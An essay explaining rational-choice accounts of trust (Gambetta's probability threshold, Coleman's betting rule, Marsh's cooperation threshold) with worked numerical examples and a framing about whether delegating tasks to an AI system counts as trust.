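# Trust as a subjective probability and a calculated bet, and what it says about delegating tasks to AI

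## Risk, subjective probability and expected value

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on when nothing guarantees the result, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate or a lender hands over money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, trust inherently involves risk, since a person with a guarantee would have no need to trust anyone. Philosophers, sociologists and economists mostly agree on this but disagree about what trusting someone consists of.

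Rational-choice theory, a family of models in economics and sociology, explains behaviour as a choice among options with better and worse results. In this view, trust is a judgement of odds. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined it as a level of subjective probability, and James Coleman, another sociologist, modelled the decision to trust as a bet whose possible gain and loss a person can weigh. Many philosophers reply that a well-calculated bet may be sensible without being trust. The dispute now matters in practice because people hand work to AI systems, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering customers. Both sides use a few ideas from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

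### Choosing by expected value

Rational-choice theorists assume that people act as if they chose the available option with the highest expected value, judged by their own beliefs and goals. People can act this way without calculating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes three claims a theorist might be making: that people should choose this way, that they do choose this way, or only that the rule predicts their choices, however they make them. Actual choices often depart from the rule, which is evidence against the second and third claims but not the first.

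A person can maximise expected value with unselfish goals or unsound beliefs. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners can do so by giving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that "value" in the orthodox theory means value according to the person choosing, and that the theory does not cover whether the person's desires are appropriate or their beliefs reasonable. A man with a foolish faith in a swindler can therefore hand over his savings without breaking any rule of choice, even though the belief he started from is mistaken.

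The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The stock example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, and is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker should carry the umbrella. The certain 5 is the walker's outside option, which is what a person gets by declining the gamble. In matters of trust, the outside option is usually to do the job oneself or go without.

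If the forecast stays the same but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and a dry walk with free hands 8, the walker still ranks the three results in the same order. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from carrying it. Ranking the results is therefore not enough. To weigh a risk, a person also needs to know how much better the good result is than the safe one, and how much worse the bad one is.

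Money often stands in for these values, but they are not sums of money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli observed that a rich man might reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but that a pauper would be unwise to do so because losing the 9,000 would hurt him far more.

The 0.6 is the walker's own estimate, and the walker might have misread the forecast. A subjective probability is a degree of belief, from 0 for something a person thinks impossible to 1 for something the person is sure of. Decision theorists have a standard way to measure it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if it rains. If the walker would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 60 cents, the walker's degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

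Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. Someone who would pay 60 cents for the ticket on rain and another 60 cents for a ticket on no rain would spend 1.20 euros to collect 1 euro, and lose money whatever the weather. This requirement is weak, though, and two people can meet it while holding very different views about the chance of rain. The method also works less well when beliefs are vague. A person may refuse to name a price, or may ask more to sell the ticket than they would pay to buy it. Many people feel roughly this way about a stranger or a new piece of software.

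The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this in the 1920s, remarked that in a sense every decision is a bet. By that reasoning, leaving an umbrella at home is a bet that it won't rain, and lending money to a friend is a bet that the friend will repay it.

### A trusts B to do X

"A trusts B" is usually short for what the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote as "A trusts B to do X". People seldom trust anyone with everything. A woman may trust her brother to keep a secret but not to repair her car's brakes. Other writers define the third part, X, differently. For the philosopher Annette Baier, it is a valued thing that A leaves in B's care, and for some later authors it is a whole domain of activity. A few reject the three-part form. Karen Jones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, argues that it misses "basal" trust, a basic kind that terror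 often undermines. The probability account needs the third part, because a probability has to be the probability of something.

Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, illustrates the scheme with a loan. Peter lends John 20 euros and expects them back. In everyday speech, people mix up Peter's belief about how likely John is to repay, Peter's act of lending the money and planning on its return, and whether John has the honesty and means that would lead him to repay, which doesn't depend on what Peter thinks of him. Bauer uses "trust" only for the belief, which he defines as A's subjective estimate of B's trustworthiness. He defines trustworthiness as the objective probability that B will do what A prefers. He complains that researchers often confuse expectations with behaviour.

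The complaint is fair, because belief, act and trustworthiness come apart in ordinary life:

- Peter may be sure of John and still keep the 20 euros, because he needs them himself.
- Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car while believing that the teenager may well abuse the privilege, in the hope that the gesture will teach responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The act is there and the confidence is not.
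- John may be perfectly honest though nobody has ever lent him a cent.
- Peter may be confident and wrong.

Trust is hard to measure by watching what people do, because the decision to rely on someone depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Peter might lend money to someone he thinks unlikely to repay if the sum is trivial and he values the friendship highly. An observer who knows only that he lent the money cannot infer how likely he thought repayment was. Similarly, the number of people who use an AI system is weak evidence of their confidence in it unless one also knows what they stood to gain and lose.

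Bauer also answers two objections to treating trust as a probability. The first is that risk seems essential to trust, yet a person whose probability is 1 sees no risk. Bauer replies that even complete confidence is an expectation about the future and may turn out wrong. This reply works if the risk that matters is the one an outsider would see. It is weaker against those who think a trustor must accept being vulnerable, which is hard to do without noticing the vulnerability. The second objection is that probabilities make trust sound too calculating. Bauer replies that the definition does not claim that trust is rational, since the estimate can be biased or silly. He is right about the definition, but the objection has more force against theorists who also explain the decision to rely on someone by multiplying that estimate by gains and losses.

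Bauer thinks B can be a machine, and uses a die, a car and a plane as examples of B, with "won't crash" as the behaviour X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, takes trust between people as the model, and reports that most who write on the subject would accept talk of trust in institutions or robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people.

### The trust game

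Economists have a laboratory version of Peter's position, the trust game, in which one player chooses whether to hand money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep most of them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) ran one at Harvard Business School for *Trust, risk and betrayal*. As Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe it, the trustor starts with 10 dollars. If the trustor keeps the money, each player gets 10 dollars. If the trustor hands it over, the trustee receives 30 dollars and can either split it evenly or keep 22 and give back 8.

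| What happens | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor keeps the money | 10 | 10 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee shares | 15 | 15 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee takes the larger part | 8 | 22 |

The players in the experiment were anonymous and played each other only once, so the trustee had no reputation to protect. A trustee who cares only about money takes 22 rather than 15, and a trustor who foresees this keeps the 10. Both then finish with 10, though each would have had 15 if the trustor had trusted and the trustee had repaid that trust. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) point out in *Betrayal Aversion* that this is the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

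The trustor's gain and loss are the differences between the payoffs in the table and the outside option of 10, which the trustor gets by not trusting. If the trustee shares, the trustor has 15, so the gain G is 15 − 10 = 5. If the trustee does not share, the trustor has 8, so the loss L is 10 − 8 = 2. The loss is not 7, the difference between 15 and 8, because the trustor would have had only 10 without trusting.

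The decision now depends on p, the trustor's subjective probability that the trustee will share. A trustor who puts p at 0.5 expects 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 11.50 dollars from handing over the money, and should do it. At p = 0.2 the expected value is 9.40 dollars, so the trustor should keep the 10 dollars. The threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29, and Coleman's rule gives the corresponding threshold for any gain and loss. These calculations treat a dollar as worth the same whether won or lost, which is reasonable for stakes this small but would not be for Bernoulli's pauper.

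The game makes it easy to tell apart the belief, the act and the trustworthiness that were combined in Peter's loan. The belief is the trustor's p, and the act is handing over the money. Trustworthiness shows in what trustees choose when they have the chance, and in this experiment 9 of the 31 (0.29) chose to share. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had picked the payoffs so that the proportion of honest trustees would fall close to the tipping point. A trustor who knew the proportion and cared only about money would have expected almost the same amount from trusting as from keeping the 10 dollars. Trustors did not know it when they decided, so they had to rely on their own estimates.

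According to traditional decision analysis, such a trustor should not care whether a person or a draw of marbles from an urn decides the result. As Bohnet and colleagues put it, "a risk is a risk is a risk". They ran experiments to test whether people behave that way, and the results bear on whether L covers everything a trustor stands to lose.

The game is also much simpler than most cases of trust. The trustee has only two options, and sharing 30 dollars takes no skill. Outside the laboratory, a trustor depends on the trustee's competence as well as its willingness, and often leaves the trustee to work out what the job requires.

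### Handing a task to an AI system

Suppose the owner of a small shop is considering whether to delegate customers' complaints to an AI system overnight, handing over both the task of answering them and the choices it involves. Her alternative is to answer them herself in the evening. G is the value of her free evening and of any replies better than hers. L is the cost of the replies that go wrong, minus the value of the time she saves even then. After watching the system handle some old complaints, she puts p, the probability of gaining G, at 0.9. According to rational-choice theory, she should delegate if the expected value of doing so is higher than that of answering the complaints herself.

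Delegating a task to a program is attractive for the same reason as relying on anyone. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, calls trust an "agency multiplier", because people who trust well get more done than they could with the same effort alone. He argues that trust also has value beyond its effectiveness compared with other ways of getting things done, because trusting people shows them respect, while threatening or deceiving them does not. His argument concerns people, and it is far from obvious what respect a person would owe a program.

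On what Jones calls "risk-assessment views", a person trusts an AI system if she judges the risk of relying on it to be low and relies on it. The usual criticism is that these views do not distinguish trust from mere reliance, such as a person's dependence on an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner but hardly betray her.

That dispute matters to the shopkeeper if weighing the odds leaves out something she would want to know before she delegates. Her L may omit part of what she puts at risk. Her p of 0.9 came from old complaints, and the system will have to decide for itself how to handle new ones. She might also reach 0.9 because the company that sells the system would lose her business if the system failed, and it is an open question whether the number would then mean the same thing. We therefore need to ask both whether handing a task to an AI system after weighing the odds is trust,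 and what the weighing would miss.

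## Gambetta's definition of trust as a probability threshold

Diego Gambetta published his definition in "Can We Trust Trust?", the last chapter of *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations* (1988), which he edited. One original reason for the volume was to understand the difficulties of developing economies, where people who would all gain by cooperating may fail to do so because they doubt each other. The contributors included economists, anthropologists, a philosopher and a biologist, and Gambetta offered the definition as a summary of what they roughly agreed on.

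Gambetta defines trust as the subjective probability a trustor gives to another person or group performing a particular action. The trustor makes the estimate before being able to monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and the action must affect the trustor's own actions. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, quotes Gambetta's explanation of the everyday usage. When we say we trust someone, we mean that we think they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them.

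Gambetta therefore uses "trust" in two ways. It can mean a probability, which may be high or low, or the judgment that this probability is high enough to act on. If Peter thinks there is a 0.3 chance that John will repay his 20 euros, he has low trust in John in the first sense and probably doesn't trust him in the second.

### The parts of the definition

The probability is a belief in the trustor's mind, so it can be mistaken. Writers who borrow the definition sometimes lose this point. MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, quotes it without the verb "assesses", which makes the probability look like a fact about the trustee. The wiki also says that many papers on systems analysis repeat Gambetta's words as if they settled the matter. The definition doesn't depend on how the trustor arrived at the probability. Cohen points out that a banker who lends on a gut feeling trusts in Gambetta's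 sense just as much as one who has studied the borrower's accounts.

The probability concerns a particular action, as in Hardin's "A trusts B to do X", so the trustor has to consider B's circumstances as well as B's character. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, another contributor to Gambetta's volume, who observed that even a trustworthy person will predictably let others down when the incentives favour it. If John is honest but about to lose his job, Peter should lower his estimate, even though his opinion of John's honesty hasn't changed.

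The action must also be performed by someone, so a farmer who expects rain is not trusting the sky. Economists who write about trust separate uncertainty about what other people will choose from uncertainty about what Furlong calls "acts of nature", although the two often occur together, so a builder can blame the weather for a delay he caused himself.

The trustor makes the estimate before being able to monitor the action. Someone who could see everything a trustee was doing, and step in at once, would not need to estimate anything. Furlong notes that economists had no use for trust while they worked with the model of a perfectly competitive market, in which everyone has perfect information and nobody can cheat. They began to consider trust when they studied markets where finding things out costs money. Gambetta adds that the trustor may never be able to monitor the action. For example,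 a man who tells a friend a secret may never learn whether the friend passed it on.

Lastly, the action has to affect what the trustor does, which rules out idle opinions. Dasgupta set aside remarks such as "I trust your family is well" for the same reason, since the speaker risks nothing on the family's health.

### A scale from 0 to 1 and a threshold that moves

Gambetta's scale runs from 0, complete distrust, to 1, complete trust, with uncertainty at 0.5. A person who is sure that John will not repay can plan as confidently as one who is sure that he will, while a person at 0.5 doesn't know what to expect.

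However, a probability of 0.5 can reflect two different states of mind. Peter might choose it because he has never met John and has no idea whether he would repay a loan, or because he has lent John money a hundred times and been repaid fifty times. One more loan would teach Peter a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

Gambetta uses "blind trust" to mean a disposition to assign someone a probability of 1 and keep it there whatever the evidence. Blind distrust is the same disposition with a probability of 0. Certainty alone does not make trust blind, so a woman who is certain of her sister after forty years does not trust her blindly if she would change her mind on finding her sister's hand in her purse.

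The threshold is the point on the scale above which the trustor is willing to cooperate. Gambetta does not fix it at 0.5 or anywhere else. It moves with what is at stake, with the alternatives and with the trustor's own disposition:

- Peter may think there is a 0.8 chance that John will repay any loan, and on that estimate lend him 20 euros but not 2,000. In everyday speech Peter trusts John with the small sum and not with the large one. In Gambetta's terms his belief about John is the same in both cases, and the larger loan requires a higher probability.
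- A patient with several surgeons to choose from can insist on one she is almost sure of. If there is only one surgeon within reach and the illness is serious, she may reasonably accept one she has doubts about.
- Two lenders with the same information and the same estimate may still decide differently because one of them is more cautious.

If the patient has no alternative at all, her threshold is in effect zero, and she would go ahead whatever she thought of the surgeon. Gambetta says that people in this position hope rather than trust. The economist Edward Lorenz, whom Furlong quotes, makes a similar point about someone who says "I have no choice but to trust this person". The speaker could not have done otherwise, so we don't need trust to explain what they did.

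Earlier experiments had suggested that people deciding whether to trust another player give too little weight to the chance that the player will repay them. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found that this chance had more effect on decisions when the experimenters drew participants' attention to it and stated it as an objective probability. Precise probabilities had more effect than ambiguous ones. The chance of repayment also had more effect on decisions to trust another person than the chance of success had on decisions to take a risk alone. People seem to use something like Gambetta's probability, but they use it least well when it is vague, as it usually is with strangers.

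### The freedom of others

A trustee has to be free to let the trustor down. If John could not keep the money, Peter would have nothing to estimate. Gambetta concludes that trust matters more to our decisions the more options other people have, and, like others before him, he describes it as a way of coping with their freedom. For example, a business partner with access to the accounts can let the other partner down in many more ways than a prisoner in a locked cell can let down his guard, including some the other partner has not thought of.

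People can therefore get by with less trust by taking options away. Gambetta thinks coercion is a bad way to do this. Force may secure a particular act, but it also gives the victim a motive for betrayal elsewhere, which the person using force has to keep guarding against. People can also restrict their own options, as a borrower does by leaving a watch with the lender. Contracts and promises are weaker arrangements that leave people free to default but give them more to lose by defaulting. A contract also shifts some of the trust to the courts, because the lender has to believe they will enforce it.

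All of these arrangements affect the probability as well as how high it needs to be. Peter is more confident of repayment once he is holding John's watch, though he may think no better of John. Under Gambetta's definition, this is still a higher level of trust, because the definition concerns only how likely the action is. Many people would instead say that Peter now needs to trust John less.

Discretion, the freedom to decide what the job requires, is also different from having many options. John can repay or not, and Peter knows which he wants John to do. When the trustee has to work out what the job requires, it is harder to say what "the action" is, and this has become an objection to defining trust as a probability at all.

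### Whether to trust trust

The question in Gambetta's title is whether people who want to cooperate should depend on trust. Many social scientists have advised them to depend on it as little as possible and arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperating is in people's interest whatever they think of each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod seemed to have shown that this could work, using computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other or take advantage. The winner, a very simple program called Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's last move. Programs have no beliefs about each other's honesty, so cooperation apparently doesn't require trust.

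Gambetta was not persuaded that people could do without trust. Tit for Tat has to cooperate on its first move, before it has any evidence about the other player, and a person in that position must be at least somewhat ready to suppose that the other might cooperate too. Wanting to cooperate is not enough. Two farmers might each be glad to help with the other's harvest if he expected help in return, but neither will offer if each thinks the other would take the help and then stay at home. An observer would think both men selfish, although each lacks only the belief that the other would return the help.

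Trust is hard to justify in advance because nobody can prove that a new acquaintance will never cheat. Gambetta says that trust rests less on evidence in its favour than on the absence of evidence against it, so one clear betrayal may be enough to destroy it.

Distrust is much harder to disprove, because people avoid the dealings that might show them they were wrong. A lender who is convinced that people from the next village never repay will not lend to them, so he will never see one of them repay. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. If the villagers learn that everyone takes them for cheats, they gain little by being honest, and some may stop bothering. Eventually nobody can tell whether the original suspicion was fair. Gambetta thought it might take an accident or an outsider to bring about the experiment that the people involved will not try themselves.

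Gambetta's chapter on the Sicilian mafia, earlier in the volume, describes a society in this condition. Buyers and sellers who expected to be cheated paid mafiosi to protect them. The mafiosi then had a reason to maintain some distrust, since people who came to trust each other would no longer need protection. Everyone acted sensibly given what they expected of the others, but the result was bad for nearly all of them.

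Gambetta concludes that it may be rational "to trust trust and distrust distrust". People cannot simply decide to believe that a stranger is honest, so he suggests acting as if they trusted the stranger, on a scale small enough for a disappointment to be bearable, and seeing what happens. One reason is that there is no other way to find out whether the stranger is honest. The other is that trust, unlike money, does not run out with use, and someone who receives a little of it may behave better as a result.

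This is a good argument for small trials, and it is strongest when people can expect many further dealings in which to use what they learn. It doesn't help someone who has to decide about a large risk all at once. Patient swindlers can also exploit small trials by repaying several small loans to get a big one. A trial shows only how the trustee behaves when little is at stake, so the lender has to judge whether the same person would behave that way with more to gain by cheating.

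### Marsh's cooperation threshold

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh wanted software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, to be able to decide which other agents to rely on. His doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), sets out a model of trust that a programmer could build into such an agent. In eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations*, he explains the model informally through two questions: how much trust the trustor has in this situation, and how much the situation calls for.

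The answer to the first is what Marsh calls situational trust:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the trustor stands to get, importance is how much the trustor wants it, and general trust is an estimate of the trustee based on past dealings. The answer to the second is the cooperation threshold:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

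The trustor cooperates if situational trust is above the threshold. Marsh often uses the example of parents who are deciding whether to leave a child with a babysitter. Suppose they put the utility of an evening out at 0.9, its importance at 0.8 and their general trust in the sitter at 0.75. Their situational trust is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. If they put the risk at 0.3 and the sitter's competence at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.40, and they go out. The threshold then changes with the circumstances:

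| Situation | Risk | Competence | Threshold | Situational trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | Go out |
| The child is ill | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.54 | Stay at home |
| The child is ill and the sitter is a nurse | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.54 | Go out |

This is the moving threshold that Gambetta described in words, with the sitter's skill added. Oddly, importance cancels out because it appears in both formulas. The parents should go out whenever utility × general trust is greater than risk ÷ competence, whether or not it is their anniversary. On the ordinary evening, the two values are 0.675 and 0.5. Importance affects the decision only if Marsh's basic formula is changed, for example by subtracting from the threshold the regret the parents expect to feel if they stay at home. He offers that as an option and presents the model as a starting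 point that other people should adapt.

The model also reproduces Gambetta's argument about distrust. If the sitter is new and the parents' general trust is only 0.5, utility × general trust is 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and they stay at home. In the simplest version of Marsh's rule for learning, a good experience raises general trust by a tenth of the importance of the occasion, here 0.08. One good evening would raise general trust to 0.58 and utility × general trust to 0.52, and the parents would hire the sitter from then on. But they never have that evening, so their estimate stays at 0.5 however good the sitter is. A small trial solves the problem. If the parents spend the evening next door, and this cuts the risk to 0.2, the threshold (risk ÷ competence) falls to 0.33, which is below 0.45, so they hire the sitter.

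### Marsh's doubt about probability

Marsh's model grew out of the idea of subjective probability, but he does not think trust is a subjective probability. In *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the textbook, he starts from Gambetta's definition and then objects that people in a trusting relationship do not flip a coin every morning to decide how to behave. A friend who is "more likely than not" to help does not roll a die each day to decide whether to help.

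This is true of friends, but Gambetta did not claim otherwise. A woman on a train may be 0.9 sure that she locked her front door. The door is either locked or not, so the 0.9 describes how much she knows. Furlong calls the probabilities in economists' accounts of trust "Bayesian", which means that a person can attach one to any future event, even one that somebody else has already decided. John may have firmly decided to repay the loan, and Peter, who can't read his mind, may still put the chance at 0.8. Marsh's objection would be a good one against the version of the definition that omits the word "assesses".

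His second objection is harder to answer. Someone may weigh the odds beforehand, he says, but the decision to trust is a yes or a no, and after making it the person stops considering the odds. Parents who have trusted a babysitter do not keep running back from the cinema to see whether the probability has changed. Gambetta can agree that the decision is a yes or a no, since a threshold turns a graded belief into one. He has a weaker answer to the claim that people then stop considering the odds. On his account the parents still have a probability, which would fall if the sitter didn't answer the phone. But they may have stopped asking themselves about it, and not asking is a large part of what people usually mean by trusting someone. Marsh accordingly denies that "trust, but verify" describes trust. By Gambetta's definition it can, as long as the estimate comes before the checking.

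Gambetta treats distrust as the low end of trust, but Marsh thinks distrusting someone means expecting them to act against one's interests, not just doubting that they will help. He therefore uses a scale from −1 to +1, with distrust below zero. Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben later used "untrust" for trust that is above zero but below the cooperation threshold. For example, Marsh would not expect his partner to let him operate on her brain, but she doesn't suspect him of wanting to harm her. The distinction is useful because a 0.2 probability that someone will do what we hope could describe a clumsy friend or a capable enemy, and we would want to take different precautions against them.

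On Marsh's scale, a trustor can get close to +1 but never reach it. He explains in the eCampusOntario chapter that someone who accepts another person completely, without considering the risk, has faith in them. Bauer, by contrast, counts even complete confidence as trust. Gambetta is between the two, since he allows a probability of 1 and objects only to keeping it regardless of the evidence.

### Where the threshold lies

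Gambetta says what raises or lowers the threshold but gives no formula for it. On his account, a probability of 0.7 may be enough for a small loan and too little for a large one, but he does not specify the sum at which the answer changes. Marsh has a formula, but the trustor or the programmer has to make up its inputs, which are scores between 0 and 1, and he gives no reason for dividing risk by competence rather than combining them in some other way. A justified threshold has to come from what the trustor would win or lose, which is how Coleman's rule derives it. The economist Oliver Williamson later objected that once the gains, losses and probabilities are specified, the word "trust" adds nothing.

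## Coleman's rule for when to place trust

James Coleman derived the threshold from what a trustor stands to gain and lose, starting from particular cases. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper for the 1981/82 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, he took one case from Joseph Wechsberg's book about merchant bankers and another from farming.

### The shipowner and the farmer

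One Friday afternoon a prominent Norwegian shipowner called Hambros, a London merchant bank, and asked the manager of its Norwegian department for £200,000 within half an hour. An Amsterdam shipyard had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without a cash payment. If the ship stayed in the yard over the weekend, he would lose at least £20,000 in charter fees and crew costs. The manager kept him on the line and dictated a telex asking a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard. Within three minutes the Amsterdam bank confirmed that the money was available to the yard, and the manager told the shipowner to give his captain sailing orders.

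Nobody signed a contract, so Hambros had only the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's belief that the shipowner was honest and able to do so. Coleman considered this a clear case of trust, though Williamson later disputed that.

In the other case, a farmer who had just bought his land was baling his first crop of hay when a needle in the baler broke. Rain was likely, and he needed the hay to feed his cattle through the winter. A neighbour offered to ask another farmer, whom the newcomer had never met, to bale the field for him. The second farmer came with his tractor and baler, and all the hay was in the barn before the rain arrived. When the newcomer asked what he owed, the neighbour said the second farmer wanted only the cost of the petrol. In Coleman's account, the second farmer trusted the newcomer to help him in turn when he needed it.

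Coleman draws four points from these cases:

- Placing trust is an act with consequences, and more than a feeling of confidence. The manager committed the bank's money, and the second farmer baled the field.
- The trustor voluntarily puts resources at the trustee's disposal. Hambros put up £200,000, and the second farmer gave his time and the work of his machine.
- The trustee can then do something that would otherwise have been impossible. The ship could sail, and the newcomer could save his hay.
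- If the trustee is trustworthy, the trustor ends up better off than without trusting. If not, the trustor ends up worse off. Hambros could gain future business or lose £200,000, and the second farmer could gain a helpful neighbour or lose an afternoon.

The trustor can act alone, whereas an exchange needs both sides to do something. The trustor also hands over control of something now and finds out only later whether the other person will do as hoped. Gabbay and Leenders (2002), in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, note that Coleman's later book, *Foundations of social theory*, emphasises this delay. Coleman also returns to farming in the book, observing in a passage quoted by Robbins (2016) that where neighbours lend each other tools freely, each can do his work with less equipment of his own.

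### The bet

Coleman concludes that a person deciding whether to trust someone weighs the same things as a person deciding whether to place a bet: how much he may lose, how much he may gain, and the chance of winning. "These and only these are the relevant elements," he writes. With p for the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, the rule is to place trust if

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left side is the odds that the trustee will come through, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The right side is the ratio of the potential loss to the potential gain. If the two sides are equal, the trustor has no reason to prefer trusting or not trusting.

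The rule follows from expected value. Compared with not trusting, a trustor gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected value of trusting is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's version. Multiplying out the right side instead gives pG > L − pL, which becomes p(L + G) > L, and so

p > L/(L + G)

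This is the threshold probability. In the trust game described earlier, where G was 5 dollars and L was 2, it is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The loss in the Hambros case was £200,000. Coleman does not put a figure on the gain, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Value of the business to Hambros if the shipowner repays | L/G | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 100 | 0.990 |
| £20,000 | 10 | 0.909 |

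If the business is worth £2,000, one default cancels the gain from a hundred good loans, so the manager has to be almost certain that the shipowner will repay. If it is worth £20,000, one default cancels the gain from ten. A manager who put p at 0.95 would expect to lose £8,100 on the loan if the business is worth £2,000 and to make £9,000 if it is worth £20,000. The £20,000 that the shipowner would have lost over the weekend is his money, so it matters to the bank only if it affects the chance that he will repay.

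Coleman remarks that the manager knew exactly what the bank could lose, while the gain was future business and "less precisely calculable". The manager could still use the rule to work out how much that business would have to be worth. At p = 0.99, the loan is worth making if the gain is more than about £2,020, and at p = 0.95 it has to be more than about £10,500. He might be able to judge whether a prominent shipowner's future business would bring in that much, even if he couldn't estimate the amount.

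The second farmer knew even less about his gain, since he could not tell what help he might need or when. He had a good idea of what he could lose, which was an afternoon's work and possibly a damaged baler. Coleman points out that the farmer reduced the risk of damage by operating the machine himself. This lowered his threshold without making the newcomer any more trustworthy.

### Information and intermediaries

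The Hambros manager told Wechsberg that his decision was an equation "with one unknown quantity: Will it work out?" He also said that a merchant banker lives on his information and that he tried to collect all there was in his territory. Presumably he could decide so quickly because he had gathered most of the information before the call.

Coleman explains that a trustor looks for information to move p as far as possible from the threshold, in either direction. Strong evidence that a borrower is a cheat is as useful to a lender as strong evidence that he is honest. Information is therefore most useful when p is close to the threshold.

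Suppose the business is worth £20,000 and an informant could tell the manager for certain whether the shipowner would repay. If the manager would have refused the loan without this information, it might let him make a good loan, which is worth pG on average. If he would have made the loan anyway, it might let him avoid a default, which is worth (1 − p)L.

| Manager's p | Expected value of lending | Decision without the informant | Value of the informant's answer |
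|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −£90,000 | Refuse | £10,000 |
| 0.80 | −£24,000 | Refuse | £16,000 |
| 0.91 | £200 | Lend | £18,000 |
| 0.95 | £9,000 | Lend | £10,000 |
| 0.99 | £17,800 | Lend | £2,000 |

Real informants are less reliable, but the same reasoning applies to them. A rumour that lowered the manager's estimate from 0.99 to 0.97 would make no difference, because he would lend anyway. One that lowered it from 0.92 to 0.90 would stop the loan. Coleman says that a trustor can in this way become certain that the decision is correct. The result is still uncertain, since a manager whose estimate is 0.99 can be sure that lending is right and still lose the money one time in a hundred.

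Coleman thought that the trustee's own performance was the best guide to whether to place trust, and that others in the trustor's position were likely to lead him to the decision they had already made. In the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, for example, professors had little contact with graduate students and judged them largely by what other professors thought. A student's reputation would rise quickly as each professor mistook the others' praise for independent evidence, then collapse when one of them saw disappointing work.

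Many trustors rely on an intermediary who knows the trustee better than they do. The Amsterdam bank would not have paid out £200,000 on the shipowner's word, but it did so for Hambros. Coleman calls Hambros a guarantor, because it would have had to repay the Amsterdam bank if the shipowner defaulted. The neighbour who fetched the second farmer was an adviser, who stood to lose only his reputation for good judgment. Coleman also describes entrepreneurs, who gather resources from several trustors and place them with others. His examples include investment banks in New York and Lyndon Johnson, who as Majority Leader in the US Senate could collect other politicians' votes for a bill in return for later favours.

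An adviser changes the trustor's estimate of the original trustee, while a guarantor makes that estimate less important because the trustor can rely on the guarantor to pay. The Amsterdam bank needed no opinion about the shipowner as long as it was nearly sure that Hambros would pay.

### What the rule assumes

Coleman says that the rule is for a trustor who neither avoids nor seeks risk. A large bank that makes many loans may come close to this. A small bank that could be ruined by one default might weigh a £200,000 loss as if it were £400,000. With a gain of £20,000, its threshold would then be 400,000/420,000, or 0.952, instead of 0.909.

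Some people do not weigh the odds. Gabbay and Leenders mention trustors who look only at the largest possible gain and others who try to minimize their largest possible loss, and say that both can be called rational. Someone who always minimizes the largest possible loss will never trust anyone in Coleman's sense, because the worst result of trusting is by definition worse than not trusting.

The rule also needs values for p, L and G. Coleman accepts that trustors often lack them and thinks p is often the least well known, but a rough idea can be enough. If the manager thinks p is between 0.93 and 0.98 and the business is worth £20,000, he should lend, since the whole range is above 0.909. If the business might be worth only £5,000, the threshold could be as high as 0.976, which falls within his range for p, so he needs to find out more. The rule also allows for only two results. A shipowner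 might instead repay late or repay half, and the manager would then have to give each result its own probability.

Finally, G and L depend on what the truster could do instead. Suppose Hambros could have refused the request and arranged a loan secured on the ship the following week, worth £5,000 to the bank without risk. Compared with waiting, lending at once would then gain the bank £15,000 if the loan were repaid and lose it £205,000 if the borrower defaulted. The threshold would rise to 0.932.

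James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that in Coleman's model nothing happens after a person decides not to trust, although that person could buy insurance, monitor the other party or go to court. In James's own model, someone who hires an agent chooses between trusting the agent and paying to check the work. His objection is a fair one to Coleman's examples, but the rule can accommodate it if the trustor measures G and L relative to the best of these alternatives.

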